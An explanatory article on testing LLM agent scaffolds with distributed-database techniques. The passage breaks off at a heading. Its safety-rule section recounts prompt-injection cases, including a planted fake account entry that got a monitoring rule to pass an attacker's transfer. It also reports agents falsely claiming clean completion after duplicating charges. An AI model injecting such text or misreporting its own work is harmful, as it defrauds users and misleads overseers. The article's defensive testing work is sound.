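# Checking safety invariants of LLM agent scaffolds under injected faults

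## Agent scaffolds, safety invariants and injected faults

A large language model only produces text. To let it issue a refund, edit a file or send an email, a developer wraps it in a program called an agent scaffold, which sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the operation specified in the reply and sends back the result, repeating these steps until the work is finished. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. The scaffold also asks people for approval, retries after errors and keeps the records, so much of an agent's safety depends on ordinary code. Engineers of distributed databases test this kind of code by writing down conditions that must always hold, running the system on random work, breaking parts of it on purpose, and using a second program to search the record for violations.

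In an example from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an agent renews a customer's subscription for 1,200. The payment service charges the card, but the network drops the reply. The scaffold gets only a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the service. If it resends the request, it may charge the customer twice. If it assumes success, the customer may end up with no subscription. It can also stop and hand the matter to a person, which avoids both risks but leaves the work undone.

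A benchmark score does not show which of these happened, because most benchmarks grade the end of the task. Sah and colleagues point out that an agent that blindly repeats a completed charge can pass such a test, while one that safely halts can fail it. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several machines, reports 24 runs, across four recovery set-ups, in which the agent's process was killed just after an outside service had stored the third of six stages. All 24 runs still produced exactly the expected output, but the service held 174 records instead of the 144 expected from six stages per run.

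The agent's own account is no more reliable. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. Scorers that check more than the final answer can also miss duplicates. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites Rubicon, a study of crashes around tool calls, which showed that the scorer of τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, accepts a refund paid twice.

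How much the database method can help depends on which safety rules a program can check, how a tester can reproduce a failure when the model's output varies from run to run, and how agents have failed in published studies.

### One turn of an agent

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a turn begins with a message that sets the agent to work and ends when the scaffold hands control back. It consists of steps, and in each step the scaffold calls the model once and then runs any tools requested in the reply. However, the event names in *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation of its command-line agent, use "turn" for each model call.

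Suppose a person asks an agent to renew a subscription. The scaffold first builds a request to the model from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend all of this each time, including earlier tool calls and their results, and the request grows with every step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle in one call. The scaffold then has to cut or summarise part of the request, and it may cut an instruction never to charge a card without approval.

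The model's reply contains text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a request for the scaffold to run an operation, and it gives a tool's name and arguments. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows an example agent whose scaffold looks up the name in a table of tools, parses the arguments and calls the matching function, all within a few lines. Those lines don't check whether the call should run. An unknown name or a malformed argument would throw an exception in the middle of the turn, possibly after an earlier call in the same reply had taken effect.

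A fuller scaffold first compares the call with stored rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks a person. When the tool runs, the payment service charges the card. The scaffold then appends the tool's result to the conversation and sends the next request. It usually ends the turn when a reply contains no tool call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same loop in the scaffolds Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with an added check after each result for whether the conversation has grown too long.

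The scaffold also writes a log, and the timing of each entry matters. If it logs a charge only after the tool returns, a crash between the charge and the log entry leaves the card charged with no record of the attempt. Joshi's own scaffold logs any call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it on screen. After a restart, it at least has a record that the call may have taken effect.

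### Parts and boundaries

The core of a scaffold is the engine, which runs the loop just described. Joshi places four things around it: a provider layer, the tools, a permission layer, and a sandbox. The provider layer translates between the engine and each model company's message format, and the sandbox is an operating-system restriction on what a command can reach. The engine only adds to the transcript, a log that holds enough to rebuild everything else. Larger products add a host process, which starts engines and connects them to a window, and extensions, which are files that add tools or settings. A simple command-line agent combines host and engine and may have no sandbox at all. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, divides the same program by function into six components, including a context manager that selects what the model receives, a control loop, and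 an action interface that turns model output into operations.

Many papers call all this a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" only for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that running systems keep reassembling those instructions and descriptions, so the two are not separate in practice. For testing, one word can cover the whole layer. Companies also supply this layer as a separate product. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a package that lets developers embed Claude Code's loop in their own applications and set their own tools, permissions and cost limits. A defect in such a package is also present in every application built on it.

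Most of the hard cases arise where data enters the scaffold from a source it does not control. One such source is the model, which Joshi treats as untrusted, so that "its reply is a request, not a decision". Others are tool results and web pages, and a web page can contain text written to steer the agent into paying someone. Project files may come from whoever sent the repository, and they can include settings that would give the agent wider rights, as can extensions. Text can also come from other agents, which may themselves be acting on a malicious page. Joshi adds an easily overlooked case, a turn that starts with no person present, such as one scheduled at night. No one can answer an approval request in such a turn, and a scaffold that treats the person's earlier presence as permission gives the agent authority that nobody granted.

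### Histories and effects

To say precisely what went wrong in a run, a tester needs a history: the ordered record of model replies, tool calls, results, approvals, faults and outside effects. An effect is a change in a system outside the scaffold, such as a charge on a card. The subscription case, if the scaffold retries, gives this history:

1. The model requests a renewal for 1,200.
2. The scaffold sends the request to the payment service.
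3. The service charges the card.
4. The network drops the reply, and the scaffold records a timeout.
5. The scaffold sends the request again.
6. The service charges the card a second time.
7. A reply arrives, and the model reports that the renewal went through.

The scaffold's log records two requests, one timeout and one success, but neither charge. The log would be identical if the first request had been lost in transit and the customer had paid only once. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses separate entries for what happened in the world and what the scaffold observed, which can be confirmed, failed or unknown. "Unknown" means only that the scaffold lacks the information to determine whether the charge took place. The notation also separates attempts from the logical operation, the one intended action that several attempts may serve. Without that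 separation, a program could not tell a duplicate charge from two renewals that the customer wanted.

### Why a finite history can refute safety but not liveness

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every point of every history, such as "no renewal charges the card more than once." The condition can refer to everything that has happened so far, so it can also govern order, for example by requiring that no charge happens before it is approved. A liveness property instead requires that something eventually happens, such as every renewal the customer asked for going through.

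Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the two ideas their standard form. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first i states. A property P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

This means that any execution that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In the subscription history, that point is the second charge. A refund the next morning does not help, because the card was still charged twice. The first six entries are enough to show the violation, so a tester can ignore the rest.

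P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

If the renewal has not gone through after a thousand entries, it may still go through in the next one, so no finite record rules out eventual success. As *Reactive Safety* (2011) points out, a monitor watching a running program can check safety, but it can never conclude from a finite trace that the program has violated a liveness property. A single completed renewal does confirm for good that this renewal eventually happened, whereas no finite history can confirm that a second charge will never come. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the term "guarantee properties" for properties that some finite prefix can always confirm.

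Many rules that people care about combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For "exactly one charge", the safety property is at most one charge and the liveness property is at least one. A test can refute the safety property, but it needs a deadline to refute the other. "The renewal goes through within an hour of the request" is a safety property, because it is violated once the hour passes with no renewal. Somebody has to choose the deadline, though, and a healthy run that takes longer will fail. Joshi's scaffold gives a failing model provider about ten minutes when a person is watching and an hour or more when nobody is.

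Alpern and Schneider treat a program that stops as repeating its final state for ever, so a finished run without a charge has broken the rule. But a tester can't always just wait for a run to finish, because agents seldom end so cleanly. A scaffold can resume from its log after a crash, and a request that timed out may still be travelling towards the service. Li's benchmark therefore has to declare an end. It lets every request still in flight complete, and only then counts effects.

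### Faults and checkers

Lost replies may be rare in normal use, so a tester causes them. A fault here is a failure introduced on purpose, such as having a program between the scaffold and the payment service discard the first reply after a charge. To measure the fault's effect, the tester also needs a run without it. Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same random seed, once undisturbed and once with a lost reply. Agents completed 83.54% of the undisturbed runs. When the undisturbed run succeeded, the matching run with a lost reply succeeded only 46.72% of the time. The two models in that experiment were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so it would be a mistake to apply the exact figures to the strongest current agents, but the gap also appeared when the researchers tested commercial models.

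Interruptions also happen when no one injects them. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs on AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, in which the agent's own code failed after some of its changes had already gone through. They estimate that the agent's recovery left harm behind in 24.6% of such cases (95% interval, 15.6% to 34.4%).

The checker is the code that reads a history or the outside state and determines whether a violation occurred. Li's checker reads a ledger of every effect the simulated services carried out, and uses no language model as judge. It computes two verdicts. The task counts as done if enough of the required effects are still in place at the end. It counts as done exactly once only if no required effect happened too often, including any that the agent later reversed. A double charge followed by a refund therefore counts as done, but not as done exactly once.

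Checkers can have bugs too. Trofimov and Novikov built a tool to compare snapshots of AppWorld's databases, but it at first skipped large tables, so every comparison of shopping carts came out empty and looked harmless. They found the bug by testing the tool on changes it should have reported. A checker that finds no violations deserves little trust unless it has already flagged a planted one.

### Scaffold defects and bad decisions by the model

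Suppose the model requests the deletion of an account that nobody wanted deleted, and the scaffold's rules require a person's approval. If the scaffold asks and the person declines, the model has made a bad decision but the scaffold has worked. If the scaffold deletes the account without asking, the scaffold has a defect. The scaffold can also be at fault when the model is not. In one of Li's set-ups, a layer around the tools repeated any request that timed out, up to three times, before telling the model about the problem. The share of episodes in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Better judgement by the model could not have prevented those repeats, but a change to the retry code would prevent them for every model.

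Some bad decisions break no rule that a scaffold could reasonably enforce. In the AppWorld runs, one agent created an address record with the text of a message in the street field. This action didn't repeat an earlier one and needed no special permission. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, checking whether agents wrote to the wrong object or contacted the wrong person along the way. It found a violation rate of 38.8% on tasks built around an ambiguity. Detecting such errors requires a statement of what each task allowed, which is much more specific than a general invariant.

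Li also ran three production scaffolds and a minimal one with the same model and found that they behaved almost identically, so the choice among those four seems hardly to matter for duplicates after a failed call. But this doesn't settle whether scaffolds need separate tests, because Li injected faults only into the outside services. None of the faults crashed the scaffold itself or concerned approvals. Xiong and colleagues examined the code of ten widely used open-source agents and identified the parts of each scaffold that depend on model output. The developers' own tests exercised 44% of those lines on average, from 5% in one project to 93% in another. Using tests generated for the purpose, Xiong and colleagues found 122 bugs in the scaffolds, 88 of them previously unknown.

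## How distributed databases are tested

A distributed database keeps copies of its data on several machines so that it can survive the loss of one. Many failures in such a system arise in the code that runs after something else has failed. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 user-reported failures in five storage and data-processing systems, including Cassandra, HBase and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that most or all users were affected. In 92% of these catastrophic failures, the software detected a survivable error but handled it wrongly. In 35%, the mistake was trivial, such as an error handler that was empty or contained only a note to finish it later. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

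The percentages explain why database testers put so much work into causing errors, but they don't measure the share of all bugs that lies in error handling, because these failures had all got past the developers' own tests. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures, so a tester rarely needs a large cluster.

### Random tests of a stated property

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) generates test cases at random, so the programmer doesn't have to think of each one. The programmer states a property, a condition that should hold for every input, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs. One property in the paper is that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck can report the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after a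 single test. Joining them and reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], but reversing each one and joining them in the original order gives [2, 1, −2].

The code that produces a test's inputs is called a generator, and a poor one can make the test nearly worthless. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but only 19 used a list with more than one element, because long random lists are seldom sorted. In a second case, over 95% of the tests that weren't discarded covered the same easy situation. A custom generator cut that share to between 20% and 25%. Testing a scaffold with random text in place of a language model's replies would cause the same problem, because almost none of the text would form a valid tool call.

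Random counterexamples can also be too large to understand. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, added a function that lists smaller values similar to a given one, such as the branches of a tree. When a test failed, his version tried the smaller values to see if any also failed, which testers now call shrinking.

Testing a database requires a further step, because its answer to a request depends on what clients stored earlier. A stateful property-based test generates a sequence of operations and runs it on both the real system and a reference model, which is a much simpler program with the same intended behaviour, not a language model. Claessen and Hughes had already used this kind of comparison on programs without stored state when they checked a complicated logic solver against a plain one and found three bugs. In 2002 they published a second paper, on testing programs with side effects.

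For a database that stores values under names, the reference model can be an in-memory dictionary. Suppose the database returns a value after 60 random operations that the dictionary no longer contains. The tool removes some operations and reruns the rest. If the shorter sequence still fails, the tool keeps it and tries to remove more. It might end with four operations: store a value, delete it, restart the machine, and read the value. A developer would then suspect that the deletion never reached the disk.

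This comparison assumes that each sequence has one correct answer. When several clients use the database at once, two writes may take effect in either order, and a write that timed out might not have taken effect. The checker must therefore accept any result that some permitted order could produce.

### Jepsen

Kyle Kingsbury's Jepsen is an open-source testing library and a consultancy that publishes analyses made with it. A Jepsen test runs on a control machine, which sets up the database on a group of other machines. A generator produces random operations, and several processes carry them out, each through its own client. Another process, the nemesis, injects faults, such as cutting the network between machines, killing a program or setting a clock wrong. The test records the start and end of each operation in a history, so that a checker can tell which operations overlapped. After the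 run, the checker searches the history for results that the database's guarantees forbid.

Jepsen's documentation includes an example from etcd, a store for small but important data such as configuration. One transaction, a group of operations that should take effect together or not at all, tried to append 11 and 12 to a list, and its client received an error. Another transaction then read the list, which contained 12. No successful transaction had appended 12, so the database had kept data from a transaction it had reported as failed. A program that retried after the error would have appended 12 twice.

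The bug can also be in the client. In 2024 Jepsen traced lost updates and other anomalies in etcd tests to jetcd, a client library. Its retry code could submit one transaction several times and make a committed transaction look like a failed one. Like jetcd, an agent scaffold sits between the caller and an outside service and has to interpret errors.

In *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2* (October 2026), Kingsbury tested Conductor, a workflow orchestrator that does some of a scaffold's work. It runs tasks in a set order, passes the output of one to the next and stores its progress. Conductor permanently abandoned some workflows and lost others. It marked still others as completed although their tasks had never run, so a test that checked only the final status would have counted them as successes. It also ran the same task several times at once more often than expected. Orkes, which funded the study,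 fixed the three serious problems in version 5.5.6.

Some bugs appear without any injected fault. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) described 96 issues in a database designed for AI workloads, most of which needed only one server and one client to appear. A tester who injects faults from the first run could easily attribute such bugs to the faults.

Jepsen tests the programs that customers run, so the bugs it finds can happen in production. But the tests are nondeterministic, so a bug found in one run may not appear in the next. A run without violations can't prove that the database is correct.

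### A cycle between two transactions

Many databases promise that transactions are serializable: the results must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time, in some order. Two transactions can break this promise even when each looks normal on its own. Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020), in *Elle*, give an example from YugaByte DB, here slightly shortened:

- T₁ appends 837 to list 3 and reads list 4 as […, 874, 877, 883].
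- T₂ appends 885 to list 4 and reads list 3 as […, 831, 833, 836].

T₁'s copy of list 4 lacks the 885 that T₂ appended, so T₁ must have come before T₂. But T₂'s copy of list 3 lacks T₁'s 837, so T₂ must have come before T₁. No order satisfies both conditions. This can do real damage when a write depends on a read. For example, two workers might each check the other's list to see whether a job is taken, find that it isn't, and both take it.

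Elle, the checker in the paper's title, finds such contradictions in much larger histories. It treats each transaction as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from Tᵢ to Tⱼ in three cases:

- **Write–write:** Tⱼ writes the version of an object that directly follows the version Tᵢ wrote.
- **Write–read:** Tⱼ reads the version Tᵢ wrote.
- **Read–write:** Tⱼ writes the version that directly follows the one Tᵢ read.

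A path of arrows that returns to its starting point is a cycle, and the arrows in it determine which guarantee the database has broken. The YugaByte cycle has two read–write arrows. It violates serializability but not snapshot isolation, a weaker guarantee. A cycle with exactly one read–write arrow violates both guarantees.

To draw the arrows, Elle needs the order in which the database applied the writes, and most databases don't report it. Kingsbury and Alvaro solved this by having transactions append unique values to lists. Every value can be traced to one transaction, and since lists only grow, a single read of [1, 2, 3] gives the order of all three writes. If the transactions had overwritten a number instead, the earlier values would be gone. A value that occurs twice also shows that a client or the database applied one write twice. A tester of agents can use the same method by giving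 each renewal its own reference and having the simulated payment service keep a list of charges, since a final balance alone would not show which renewal the service had charged twice.

Elle's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history. Knossos, an earlier Jepsen checker, searches through possible orders of the transactions. If c transactions are simultaneous, there can be c! orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten transactions. Knossos often ran out of time or memory after a few hundred transactions, while Elle checked hundreds of thousands in tens of seconds.

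Kingsbury and Alvaro applied Elle to four databases and found anomalies in all of them. In TiDB, anomalies were frequent even without faults. When two transactions conflicted, TiDB ignored the conflict and reapplied one transaction's writes. Switching off this retry mechanism revealed a second one, which was undocumented and also on by default.

When a transaction times out and the client doesn't learn whether it committed, Elle records it as neither committed nor aborted. Kingsbury and Alvaro proved that, for suitable test data such as these lists, the anomalies Elle infers do not depend on guesses about what the clients could not see. For cycles, the proof assumes that no transaction read or built on data from an aborted one, which would be a worse error. Elle can still miss anomalies, and the proof covers the method but not the code. In October 2026, Jepsen announced in *Distributed Systems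 Safety Research* that a new release had fixed a major safety bug in Elle's test for objects that clients overwrite, caused by two errors in a library of data structures.

### Deterministic simulation

On real machines, the timing of messages and program threads varies from run to run. Deterministic simulation removes this variation. A pseudo-random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If every delay, crash and scheduling choice comes from that sequence, the seed and the version of the code determine the whole run, so a developer can repeat a failure.

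*What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) explains how engineers prepare a program for this kind of testing. They change the code so that it receives its clock, network and disk from outside, which lets a test replace the real ones with simulated ones. All the database's machines run in one process on one thread, so the simulator can choose what happens next. In one example, a function reads a file in blocks of 4,096 bytes but copies a full block even when the disk returns fewer bytes. The simulated disk returns random amounts, so the test will eventually expose the bug and print the seed.

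Apache Iggy, a message-streaming system, uses a simulator of this kind. The simulator advances a whole cluster in steps of ten milliseconds, and one 64-bit seed determines how long each packet takes, when machines crash and when the program switches between tasks (Vemula, 2026, *Apache Iggy's migration journey to clustering powered by Viewstamped Replication (part 3)*). It stores the machines' logs in its own memory, so a log survives when its simulated machine crashes. A tester of scaffolds needs the same arrangement to check what an agent does when it restarts from its log. For about three months in 2026, the simulator was the only program that could run Iggy's clustering code.

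FoundationDB, a distributed database, helped popularize deterministic simulation testing, and TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has developed it further. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* describes a simulator that runs the real storage code and the code that machines use to agree on the order of requests. Simulated time can pass faster than real time, so the simulator can cover months of operation in minutes. In a simulator, a scaffold's ten-minute wait for a failing model provider would likewise take almost no time.

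TigerBeetle's simulator can also inspect each machine's state. Whenever a machine commits a request, the simulator compares it with the same request on every other machine that has committed it. A client might not notice a mismatch until much later, if ever. In production, TigerBeetle still runs some checks that need less computation, and these deliberately crash a machine that has diverged. The database may then become unavailable, but it won't return wrong data. A scaffold could similarly halt when its log and its approvals don't match.

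Simulation also has limits, because engineers have to imitate every outside system and can only imitate the failures they know about. A seed may no longer reproduce a failure once the code changes, so developers need to write a separate test for each important failure. Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB's simulator, says that most of the effort went into finding out what the tests weren't covering. He says it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulator that seems busy but explores very little.

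Wilson also recalls that FoundationDB's customers reported only one or two bugs in the company's history, though he now works at Antithesis, which sells simulation testing. TigerBeetle's record is more mixed. Jepsen (2026) reports that tests of TigerBeetle in 2025 found seven crashes, requests that the software retried forever, and two safety issues, one of which left results out of some queries. TigerBeetle's central guarantee about the order of transactions appeared to hold. TigerBeetle's own simulator had missed these problems, so it makes sense to use both simulation and Jepsen-style tests.

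Since December 2025, Jepsen has also been able to take its random choices from a seed and to run inside Antithesis, which executes whole programs in a deterministic environment. Without Antithesis, the seed fixes only the test's choices, such as which operations to send, because the order in which the database's threads run can still vary between runs.

### Choosing faults by working backwards

A fault schedule lists which faults occur at which points of a run. There are usually far too many possible schedules to try, and most random faults hit something that doesn't affect the outcome. In *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015) instead start from a successful run and work out what its outcome depended on. Their tool, Molly, records the messages and stored data that led to the outcome, which are called its lineage.

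Suppose the good outcome is that machine B holds a record. Machine A sent the record directly to B in message m₁. It also sent the record to machine C in m₂, and C passed it on to B in m₃. B therefore holds the record if

m₁ ∨ (m₂ ∧ m₃),

which means that either m₁ arrives, or both m₂ and m₃ do. To keep the record from B, a fault schedule has to drop m₁ and at least one of the other two messages. Dropping only m₂ and m₃ would waste a run.

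A solver finds a set of faults that would block every known route, and Molly runs the program again with those faults. If B ends up without the record, Molly has found a bug. If B still receives it, the program must have used another route, such as a retry. Molly adds that route to the formula and solves it again. The search ends when no set of faults within the tester's limits could block all the routes, which shows that no such faults can prevent the good outcome for that program and input.

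Random testing can't give an assurance like that. But the assurance depends on a complete record of what caused what, which Molly obtained by requiring programs to be written in a special logic language. In an agent, the lineage would pass through the language model, and nobody can tell from a reply which parts of the conversation the model needed to produce it. A tester could still use the idea to choose promising faults, but would lose the assurance.

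### From databases to agents

Each ingredient has a counterpart in a test of an agent scaffold. One counterpart is the scripted model, which returns chosen or random replies in place of a real language model.

| Ingredient | In a distributed database | In an agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | No acknowledged write disappears | No renewal charges the card more than once |
| Generator | Random reads, writes and transactions | Random tasks, or random tool calls from a scripted model |
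| Reference model | A dictionary in memory | A small program that tracks approvals and the effects that should exist |
| Fault injector | Cut networks, killed processes, wrong clocks | Lost tool replies, scaffold crashes, false tool results |
| History | Start and end of each operation | Model replies, tool calls, results, approvals, faults and effects |
| Checker | Search for cycles between transactions | Comparison of outside effects with approvals and intended operations |
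| Seeded run | The seed fixes time, scheduling, network and faults | The seed fixes the scaffold's surroundings, but not a real model's replies |
| Lineage | Messages and copies behind a stored record | Log entries, tool results and approvals behind a correct effect |
| Shrinking | Fewer operations and faults | Fewer model replies, tool calls and faults |

The database methods assume a precise specification, code that is deterministic under a seed, runs that use little compute, and state the tester can reset. All four assumptions hold less well for agents. Elle can check serializability because database researchers have defined exactly which kinds of cycle it forbids. "At most one charge per renewal" is nearly as exact, but "contact only the right people" depends on what the user meant.

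A real language model may give different answers to the same request, so using a fixed seed for everything else doesn't make a run repeatable. Runs also take longer and usually cost more. TigerBeetle can simulate months of operation in minutes, but an agent may need hundreds of model calls for a single task. Replacing the real model with a scripted one makes scaffold runs fast, cheap and repeatable, but these runs can't show how often a real model would request the dangerous operation.

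Agent scaffolds are also hard to reset between tests. Jepsen can delete a test database and start again, but a tester can't unsend an email or erase a payment from a bank's records. Testers therefore need simulated services, and a simulated payment service fails only in the ways its developers thought to include. If the real service sometimes charges a card and then returns an error, but the simulated one never does, the scaffold can pass every test and still charge a customer twice.

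## Which safety rules can be written as invariants

Designers of agent tests often leave their safety rules unstated. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no safety rules and expected it to follow common sense. In another 24%, they gave only a goal, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining its key word. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the missing rules from the way the benchmarks graded agents, but the grades often conflicted. One benchmark has two tasks that no single rule fits. In the first, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead qualifies, because the answer is private. In the second, it should answer an almost identical question.

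The result was better for three benchmarks with explicit rules, where Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%). Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The percentage is only a rough guide because a language model wrote one of the three rule sets, for an assistant that handles medical records. Testing scaffolds also requires rules about crashes, retries and stops, which an airline's refund policy wouldn't cover.

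### Three tests of a rule

A rule can serve as a safety invariant for a scaffold if it passes three tests:

- A checker can observe everything the rule mentions.
- A finite history is enough to show a violation.
- The rule should hold whatever the model replies.

Recorded runs lack the events a rule refers to more often than one might expect. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines five rules of the form "no destructive action without an earlier approval", covering deletions, payments, emails and similar actions. It applies them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and web pages is meant to misdirect an agent. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so a rule fired whenever the agent took one of these actions. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the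 runs with no attack.

Better logging would not have solved this, because the user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. τ-bench, which preceded τ²-bench, requires agents to ask customers for confirmation, and 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs contained clear permission before the agent changed a record. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every log entry, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and the state before and after. A scaffold has access to all of these when it calls a tool.

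An invariant must be refutable by a finite run, so liveness properties don't qualify unless the tester adds a deadline. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give an example in *AgentLTL*, a language for rules about tool calls: a citation must eventually follow every search. Their software defers checking such rules until the run has finished.

A rule that should hold whatever the model replies is a rule about the scaffold. For example, "No account is deleted without approval" should hold even if the model requests a deletion in every reply. A better model breaks fewer rules, but that doesn't guarantee that a rule holds for every reply. In τ²-bench, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

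The tester also doesn't need to predict the right answer to check such a rule, because an invariant excludes certain histories and permits all others. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent may respond to the same request in several acceptable ways, so a test can't simply compare its output with a stored one.

### Six rules as formulas

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant language for rules about agents. In this logic, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) means that at every point, if the user has not logged in, the agent does not access the data. The formulas below use numbered positions instead, which makes counting easier. The notation x@i means that event x is the i-th entry in the history. Each formula must hold for every i, j, action and call it mentions, and at every point of the run.

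**Authority.** No action that needs approval takes effect without an earlier, matching approval that nobody has revoked:

effect(a)@i ⇒ there are j < k < i with approve(a)@j and send(a)@k, and no revoke(a) between j and k.

The formula includes the time when the scaffold sends the request, because a person may withdraw an approval while the request is on its way to the payment service. The charge then happens after the approval is withdrawn, but the scaffold could not have prevented it.

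In the formula, a has to stand for one exact action, such as renewing a certain subscription for 1,200, not for payments in general. Kekatos and colleagues likewise propose tying each approval to a payee and an amount. Joshi is stricter about stored permissions to run a command outside the sandbox, which apply only if the new command is byte-for-byte identical to the approved one. The formula still permits two charges after one approval, so it needs a separate rule against duplicates.

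To apply the formula, a checker needs each approval with its exact action and source, each revocation, each request the scaffold sends, and the effects the outside service recorded. The source matters because a model can write "already approved" in its description of a call. Attackers can also tamper with the history that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged any transfer to a payee who had not appeared in earlier account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it flagged 24% of harmless runs and caught 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 44% and 79.2% for a rule that flagged every transfer. When the researchers planted one line, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker as a payee, the transfer passed in 94% of the runs that the rule had previously flagged.

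Under the repaired rule, a payee is trusted only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. With this change, the planted line never worked, and the results on the original runs stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup service could still defeat the rule.

**Stopping.** No tool call in turn t starts after the scaffold has accepted a stop for that turn:

stop(t)@i and start(c)@j, with c in t ⇒ j < i.

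The same should hold for new requests to the model. The checker needs numbered events, since a call and a stop can have the same millisecond timestamp. It also needs a record of when the scaffold accepted the stop, which may be slightly after the person pressed the key.

This rule does not cover calls that are already running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The scaffold immediately reported that it had aborted the command, and it sent the model no new request. But in all three attempts, the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. A tester can catch this by adding a deadline, for example that no process from the turn may still be running five seconds after the stop, and having the checker list the processes.

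**Call endings.** Each tool call ends exactly once:

ends(c) ≤ 1 at every point, and ends(c) = 1 for every call c in turn t once t has ended.

The second part must happen by the end of the turn. An ending doesn't have to be a success. Joshi's code has 21 possible outcomes in 13 classes, including refusal by the person, interruption by a stop, and "unknown" after a crash. After a crash, the checker has to wait until the scaffold restarts and closes the interrupted turn.

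The checker must match results to calls by identifier. If a scaffold matches them by order and the second of two parallel calls finishes first, it will attach the result to the wrong call, even though the number of calls still equals the number of results. Weak models sometimes send blank or repeated identifiers, and a model asked to retry a reply may reuse those from the abandoned attempt, so the scaffold has to make identifiers unique before it runs anything.

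**Budgets.** For a retry limit R and a spending cap B:

attempts(o) ≤ R for each logical operation o, and total cost ≤ B + p·m.

Here m is the highest possible cost of one request and p is the largest number of requests that can be open at once. The allowance p·m is necessary because the cost of a request is available only after the scaffold has sent it, so a scaffold can exceed B even if it stops sending once it has spent B. Without a model's price, a scaffold can't enforce a cap, and Joshi's scaffold doesn't start a capped run in that case.

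The checker should count requests where they arrive, because the scaffold's own count can be wrong. Joshi simulated a model provider that was always overloaded. One layer of the scaffold tried each request three times, and the loop around it ran six rounds, so the provider received 18 requests, but the scaffold's log showed three attempts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that the basic temporal logic of past events has no arithmetic, so a limit on a rate over a moving period needs a richer language, though a counter is enough in ordinary test code.

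**Logging.** The scaffold logs a call with side effects before it runs the tool:

start(c)@i, where c has side effects ⇒ there is a j < i with log(c)@j.

A checker that reads only the finished log may be unable to determine whether an entry arrived late. It needs the log as it stood when the tool started, and a simulated tool can supply this by copying the log file as its first action. The tester also has to decide when an entry counts as logged. Joshi counts an entry as logged once the scaffold has handed it to the operating system. Such an entry survives if the scaffold's process dies, but a power failure may destroy it.

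**Credentials.** No secret reaches a tool:

s ∉ input(c) for every call c and every secret s that c has no permission to use.

The input includes the arguments, the environment variables and every file the tool can open. A tester can plant fake keys and search for them in whatever the tools receive, as Joshi does with environment variables. The search has to include tools that run inside the scaffold's own process, because a sandbox that restricts commands doesn't affect them. The formula also needs its exception for tools that can't work without a token.

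A text search finds only exact copies, so the checker will miss a key that a command encodes before passing it on. A tester also can't tell from a single history whether a secret indirectly influenced a call, and would have to compare runs that differ only in the secret.

### Rules that resist

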